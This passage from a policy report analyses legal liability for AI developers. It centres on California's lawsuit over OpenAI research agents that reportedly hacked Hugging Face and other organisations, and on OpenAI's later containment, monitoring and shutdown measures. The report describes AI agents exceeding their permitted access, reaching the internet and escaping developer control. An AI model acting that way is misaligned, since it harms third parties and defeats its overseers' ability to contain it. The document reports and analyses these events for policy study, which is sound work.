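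The deception claim has a different weakness. It punishes OpenAI for the difference between what it told people and what it did, which OpenAI could remove by promising less instead of improving its testing. Only the nuisance claim clearly targets the dangerous testing itself.

#### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems (statement from CNBC, quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

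Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is common. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But following common industry practice doesn't necessarily protect a company in court, as the 1932 tugboat case showed.

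#### Safety changes before and after the lawsuit

OpenAI made most of its known changes before California sued:

| Date in 2026 | Legal or public pressure | OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the attack | |
| August 19 to 26 | | It announces more isolated testing, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring |
| September | California announces an investigation | |
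| September 20 to October 1 | | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 28 | | It publishes guidelines for documenting the safety of training |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena | |
| October 1 | | It resumes training, without live internet access |
| October 14 | Iowa's lawsuit includes a claim over the testing of agents | |
| November 9 | | It announces Control Room, a system for stopping AI workloads |
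| November 16 | California sues | |
| November 18 | | It publishes an account of its safeguards |

The first changes came within weeks of the attack. On August 19, before California had announced any investigation, Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI was strengthening safeguards for its most advanced models. OpenAI could still have been trying to avoid lawsuits, since it would have known that its agents' attack on someone else's computers created a legal problem. The Pennsylvania Attorney General also announced, in an undated statement titled *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, that 15 states wanted answers from the company.

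But OpenAI had other reasons to act. The agents had compromised its own systems, which, as with ransomware, gave it a reason to improve its defences even without a lawsuit. Its models were also becoming more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at that level.

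The 11-day pause seems to have had a technical cause. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitors detected another research model gaining limited internet access. The pause began ten days before the subpoena and ended the day after it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, instead dates the model's access to September 2, which would mean OpenAI took 18 days to begin the pause.

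OpenAI says it now trains models without live internet access, monitors everything its most capable research models do, and has other models try to break out to find weaknesses. If a model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the work. Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

Most of this information comes from OpenAI, but outsiders have checked some of it. On October 22, three weeks after the company resumed training, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The new safeguards were therefore incomplete, though OpenAI had allowed an outside review. By then it had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

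Other responses changed only documents, at least at first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. The paper presents its recommendations as initial guidelines. It describes full safety cases, the structured arguments used in industries such as aviation, as an aspiration. Publishing such a document doesn't itself change how OpenAI trains models, though the document could eventually lead to changes.

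There is little to report since California sued OpenAI. The account that OpenAI published two days later mostly describes safeguards it already had, and two days was too short a time to rebuild a research programme. The lawsuit might still lead to further changes, particularly if the court orders them.

### Changes without a lawsuit or a fine

Governments have forced faster and larger changes by other means. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described these events in an October analysis of what it called a de facto licensing system.

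A developer facing a lawsuit can compare the likely damages with the profit from keeping a model available. The Commerce Department's order gave Anthropic no such choice, so the order worked at once, even though Anthropic didn't have to pay anyone. The order was still a sanction in a broad sense, because Anthropic lost 19 days of sales from the affected models. But withdrawing the models shows only that the government can control who uses them, not that they were any safer when they returned.

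Developers have also delayed their own work. In November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI says it has also postponed some models for safety reasons, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

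Judging by time alone, Anthropic's delay is at least as large a change in research practice as anything that followed a lawsuit. But Anthropic was under some outside pressure. Amodei was campaigning for a law that would slow down the leading developers, and the delay made that campaign more credible. Anthropic could also see how the Hugging Face attack had hurt OpenAI. If the attack and the investigations that followed influenced the decision, legal pressure on one company may have changed another company's research, and comparing the two companies would hide that effect.

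### Products changed faster than research

The gap between a legal step and a company's response varies with the kind of change. In this table, a change that came first appears as "before":

| Company and legal step | Change | Timing | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Garcia lawsuit | Filters and warnings for minors | Same day | Product |
| Character.AI, Garcia lawsuit | No open-ended chats for minors | A year after | Product |
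| OpenAI, Italian order | Privacy notices, objection form, age question | 29 days after | Product and policy |
| OpenAI, Raine lawsuit | Parental controls | 34 days after | Product |
| OpenAI, Raine lawsuit | Better answers to people in distress | About two months after | Training |
| xAI, California investigation | Limits on editing photographs | Same day | Product |
| Anthropic, authors' lawsuit | Buying books instead of pirating them | Six months before | Training data |
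| OpenAI, California lawsuit | Tighter isolation and monitoring of research models | About three months before | Research practice |

Companies can change a consumer feature within days or weeks when they face both bad publicity and the threat of legal action. These cases don't show which matters more, because the lawsuits attracted much of the publicity. The fast changes, such as adding a pop-up warning, were also fairly cheap, whereas Character.AI waited a year before it gave up any substantial part of its service.

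There is much less evidence that lawsuits change research. The best example is Anthropic's move away from pirated books, because the judge's ruling records a legal motive, but that case concerned copyright rather than safety. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers people in distress after families sued, which suggests that lawsuits can change how a model is trained when saved conversations show the harm. OpenAI also changed how it contains experimental models after an embarrassing attack that had also damaged its own systems, but the lawsuit came later.

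Part of this difference may arise because outsiders can see changes to products more easily than changes to research. Parents can see a new setting in ChatGPT, but nobody outside a developer would know if fear of lawsuits had led it to cancel a dangerous experiment. Plaintiffs have also mostly sued over products, so until the autumn of 2026 there was little legal pressure on research for anyone to study.

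California's lawsuit could produce better evidence. If the court made OpenAI report every loss of control to an independent inspector, the inspector could count incidents per test before and after the order. If a rival had to count its incidents in the same way, comparing the two companies' figures would show more than any announcement by either company.

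## How present penalties compare with the size of AI companies and possible disasters

California is suing OpenAI under general consumer and nuisance laws, with civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Laws written for AI allow larger penalties, but most of these penalties are still tiny next to a leading developer's revenue. The harm from a disaster, by contrast, could be far more than the company could pay.

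### What state penalties amount to

California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can owe up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish and follow a safety framework, fail to report serious incidents, or make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, shows that only the state's attorney general can sue for this penalty. Smaller developers have some of the same duties, but the law sets no penalty for violating them.

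The $1 million penalty that Schwarcz and Wolff cite is the maximum for each violation of SB 53's own rules. If a developer ignored its framework, failed to report an incident and misled the public about the risk, the state could seek up to $3 million. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so victims of a disaster could also sue for negligence, and the developer could owe more than the penalties.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again only the attorney general can sue. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). An earlier version allowed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align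 More Closely with California Law*.

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $128,000 a minute, so $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue and $3 million is about 23 minutes. Even the $10 million in New York's earlier version would have been less than an hour and a half of revenue.

Even penalties this small can work, because their effect depends on how they compare with the cost of obeying the law. Publishing a document or reporting an incident costs a large developer very little, so $1 million may be enough to make it comply. At American paper mills, the size of a fine mattered much less than whether the regulator fined anyone at all.

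Following a safety framework can cost far more than the penalty for breaking it, because it may mean delaying a model. Suppose a new model would bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue. A week's delay would cost about $130 million in revenue, so even a $1 million penalty that was sure to be imposed would hardly affect the decision. Developers also write their own frameworks, so they can reduce their legal risk by promising less.

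SB 53's definition of a reportable incident also leaves gaps. When a model escapes its developer's control but injures nobody and does little damage, the developer has to report the escape only if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53's protection for employees may do more for safety than its penalties. Staff who work on these risks can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a serious danger. Once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The attorney general can't punish violations that nobody reveals, and these employees are often the ones who know about them.

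### European fines

The EU AI Act allows much larger fines. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Three percent of a year's revenue is about 11 days' revenue, but a fast-growing company can owe much less than 11 days of its current revenue because the cap is based on the previous year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If its revenue for the whole year was four times that, the Commission could fine it at most about $170 million in 2026, which is less than a day's revenue at the latest rate.

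The maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion, or eight days' revenue at the same rate. This assumes Anthropic's revenue in 2026 is about $50 billion, which follows from the quarterly growth rates Fortune reported if fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's.

The €15 million alternative matters for companies with turnover below €500 million. A startup with turnover of €50 million could owe 30% of it. Fines for practices that the Act bans can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

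| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | State attorney general | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can fine since August 2, 2026 | 3% of the previous year's turnover, or €15 million if higher | European Commission | Under a day in 2026, about 8 days in 2027 |

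Large fines may be rare, at least at first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the Commission's first choice, with fines available if those aren't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened cases against X and others within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

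Suppose Anthropic could avoid the risk of a $1.5 billion fine by delaying the same model for a month, which would cost it about $570 million. It would expect to save money by delaying only if it thought the chance of a fine was above 38%.

The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or make the developer withdraw or recall it. If Europe provides a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing that whole market would cost the company $37 million a day. After about six weeks, the loss would exceed the $1.5 billion fine. The company would start losing revenue immediately, as with Italy's order against ChatGPT.

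### Suing under Europe's new product law

People hurt by AI in the EU will soon have better grounds for suing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products first sold or put into use from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused their injury. They don't have to prove that the company was careless.

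The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also makes this easier to prove. Once a victim has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and the court presumes the product was defective if the company doesn't. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect is likely. This should help people in the position of the British bank customers who once couldn't prove what had happened inside the bank's systems.

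Companies can't use contracts to avoid this liability, and national laws can't cap it. A criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the developer owes, although the victim still has to show that the model itself was defective. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative. That could prevent some developers from avoiding payment the way Clearview has.

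But only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital wouldn't. Savings lost to an AI-written scam don't seem to be covered either. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

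A developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for AI, because developers often can't predict what a new model will do. The directive also doesn't help a victim who doesn't know which model a criminal used, because a court can't order a developer to disclose evidence until the victim has a plausible claim against that developer.

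A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims based on carelessness by letting courts request evidence from AI companies and sometimes presume that a company's fault caused the harm, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The hospital in the example would therefore have to rely on national law.

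### Whether Congress will override the states

A federal law could override SB 53, and several proposals would. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States have continued to pass their own AI laws, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

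The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would replace them with similar national rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the US attorney general, and sometimes state attorneys general, could sue developers that broke these rules.

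The draft's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The daily charge makes a violation harder to ignore, but $1 million is only about 0.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that developers would face outside audits and court orders, which could cost them more than the fines.

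A Senate draft would go further by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, though it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

All of these are still proposals. If Congress passes a law, the most important detail for liability may be whether it still allows ordinary negligence suits. Blocking those suits could remove a developer's largest potential liability, while losing SB 53's penalties would cost the states a few million dollars per case.

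### A trillion-dollar disaster

In the standard model, the expected sanction for an accident is

q · min(sH, A)

or the chance of having to pay multiplied by the company's share of the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. Once sH reaches A, the company has nothing more to lose, so extra harm stops mattering to it.

Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A precaution that halves this chance is worth $500 million a year to society. Now consider a developer worth $800 billion, Ball's figure for Anthropic, and assume it would always be held liable for all the harm. It could lose at most $800 billion, so the precaution saves it $400 million a year on average. A developer worth only $10 billion would save $5 million.

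The next table repeats the calculation for disasters of other sizes, with the same chance of happening:

| Harm from the disaster | Yearly value of the precaution to society | To a developer worth $800 billion | To a developer worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $10 billion | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $5 million |
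| $1 trillion | $500 million | $400 million | $5 million |
| $5 trillion | $2.5 billion | $400 million | $5 million |

For the richest developers, gaps in the law could weaken the incentive for safety more than limited assets do. If courts counted only 30% of the harm and the company escaped liability half the time, a $1 trillion disaster would cost the larger developer $150 billion on average, and the precaution would save it only $75 million a year. Limited assets reduce the incentive to take the precaution by a fifth, while these legal gaps reduce it by 85%. The company's expected payment would keep rising with the harm until the disaster reached about $2.7 trillion, but it would be too low at every level of harm up to that point.

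A company's limited assets most weaken its incentive to take precautions that make a disaster smaller. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce the harm from a disaster from $5 trillion to $1 trillion without making the disaster any less likely. At the same 1 in 1,000 chance, the system is worth $4 billion a year to society. Even if developers are liable for all the harm, the system has no financial value to either developer, because the smaller disaster would still bankrupt both.

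The $800 billion is also much more than victims could collect, because a company's market value depends on its future profits, and a disaster would wipe out much of that profit. This doesn't weaken deterrence by itself, since the owners still lose the $800 billion, but it would leave many victims uncompensated.

Victims in other countries would find it especially hard to get compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The case would have raised difficult questions about which country's courts and laws applied, and he didn't pursue it. Tran thinks no single country could fully compensate the victims of the worst AI disasters. Governments often cover losses from nuclear accidents above the private insurance limit, but Tran questions whether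 taxpayers should do the same for private AI companies. Such payments wouldn't weaken the companies' reason to be careful as long as the government paid the victims and didn't rescue the owners.

### Why a company might risk ruin

A company's owners lose no more if a disaster bankrupts it than if a competitor does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an "existential race" for market share among leading AI developers. If a company expects to fail unless it moves quickly, the threat of ruinous damages may not slow it down.

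Suppose a developer worth $800 billion could cut the chance of a ruinous disaster from 1% to 0.5% by testing a model for six more months. This would save the owners $4 billion on average. But the delay would double the chance that a competitor takes the whole market, from 10% to 20%, which would cost the owners $80 billion on average. The developer would therefore release the model without the extra testing.

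If the disaster would do $5 trillion of harm, the testing is worth $25 billion to society. That is less than the $80 billion, but society wouldn't lose most of that sum, because a competitor would gain the customers and profits. The delay would be worthwhile for society if keeping a useful product off the market did less than $25 billion of harm.

Larger damages wouldn't change the developer's decision, because its owners already stand to lose everything. A rule that made every developer do the same testing might change it, since no developer would fall behind the others by testing. The rule would work less well if some competitors were in countries that didn't adopt it.

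Leaders who expect enormous gains have even less reason to wait. If they believe that winning the race would make their company worth $20 trillion, each extra percentage point in their chance of winning is worth $200 billion to them. That is enough to offset a 25% chance of losing the $800 billion the company is worth now. They might be wrong about the prize, but they act on what they believe. Founders who overestimate it are also the most likely to stay in such an expensive race, so those running the leading companies may be unusually optimistic.

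One reply is that real investors and executives fear ruin more than these calculations assume. An executive with a job and most of their family's wealth in one company can't spread the risk, and may refuse even a good bet if losing it would mean losing everything. Lenders have reason to worry about losses because they don't share in the enormous gains. They can charge risky companies more, as they did after the Apex Oil decision.

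Large, diversified shareholders have another reason to be careful. A pension fund might not mind much if one developer failed, but a trillion-dollar disaster would probably hurt many of the other companies it invests in, so it has more to lose than the value of its shares in the developer. This only makes the developer safer if the fund has some influence over its decisions.

This reply is fairly convincing for a company with a steady business and large debts, but weaker for a young company that relies on venture capital, because its investors expect many of their companies to fail and hope a few huge successes will make up for the losses. Fear of ruin also gives managers no reason to guard against a danger they don't believe in, or to limit a disaster that would ruin the company anyway.

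### The harms that liability can reach

Liability works best for harm that is large enough to sue over and small enough for the company to pay for. The lower limit depends on the cost of a lawsuit. If expert evidence about a model costs $200,000, someone who lost $10,000 won't sue alone, but 1,000 people with the same complaint could split that cost and claim $10 million together. Fines can cover some harms below this limit, because a regulator doesn't need a victim who is willing to sue.

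One serious accident might cost more than a startup with $10 million could pay, but the largest developers could pay for harm well above SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. That threshold is either $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A billion dollars is five to six days of Anthropic's revenue, and $20 billion of damage from a cyberattack would be 2.5% of an $800 billion company's value.

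For the largest developers, the range runs from individual deaths to disasters costing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. For larger disasters, a company gains more reason to be careful only if it pays earlier, as under Weil's plan for near misses, or if the law requires precautions before release. Liability still misses much of the harm within the range. For example, a company could easily pay for $50 million in stolen savings, but it won't have to if nobody can tell which model the thieves used.
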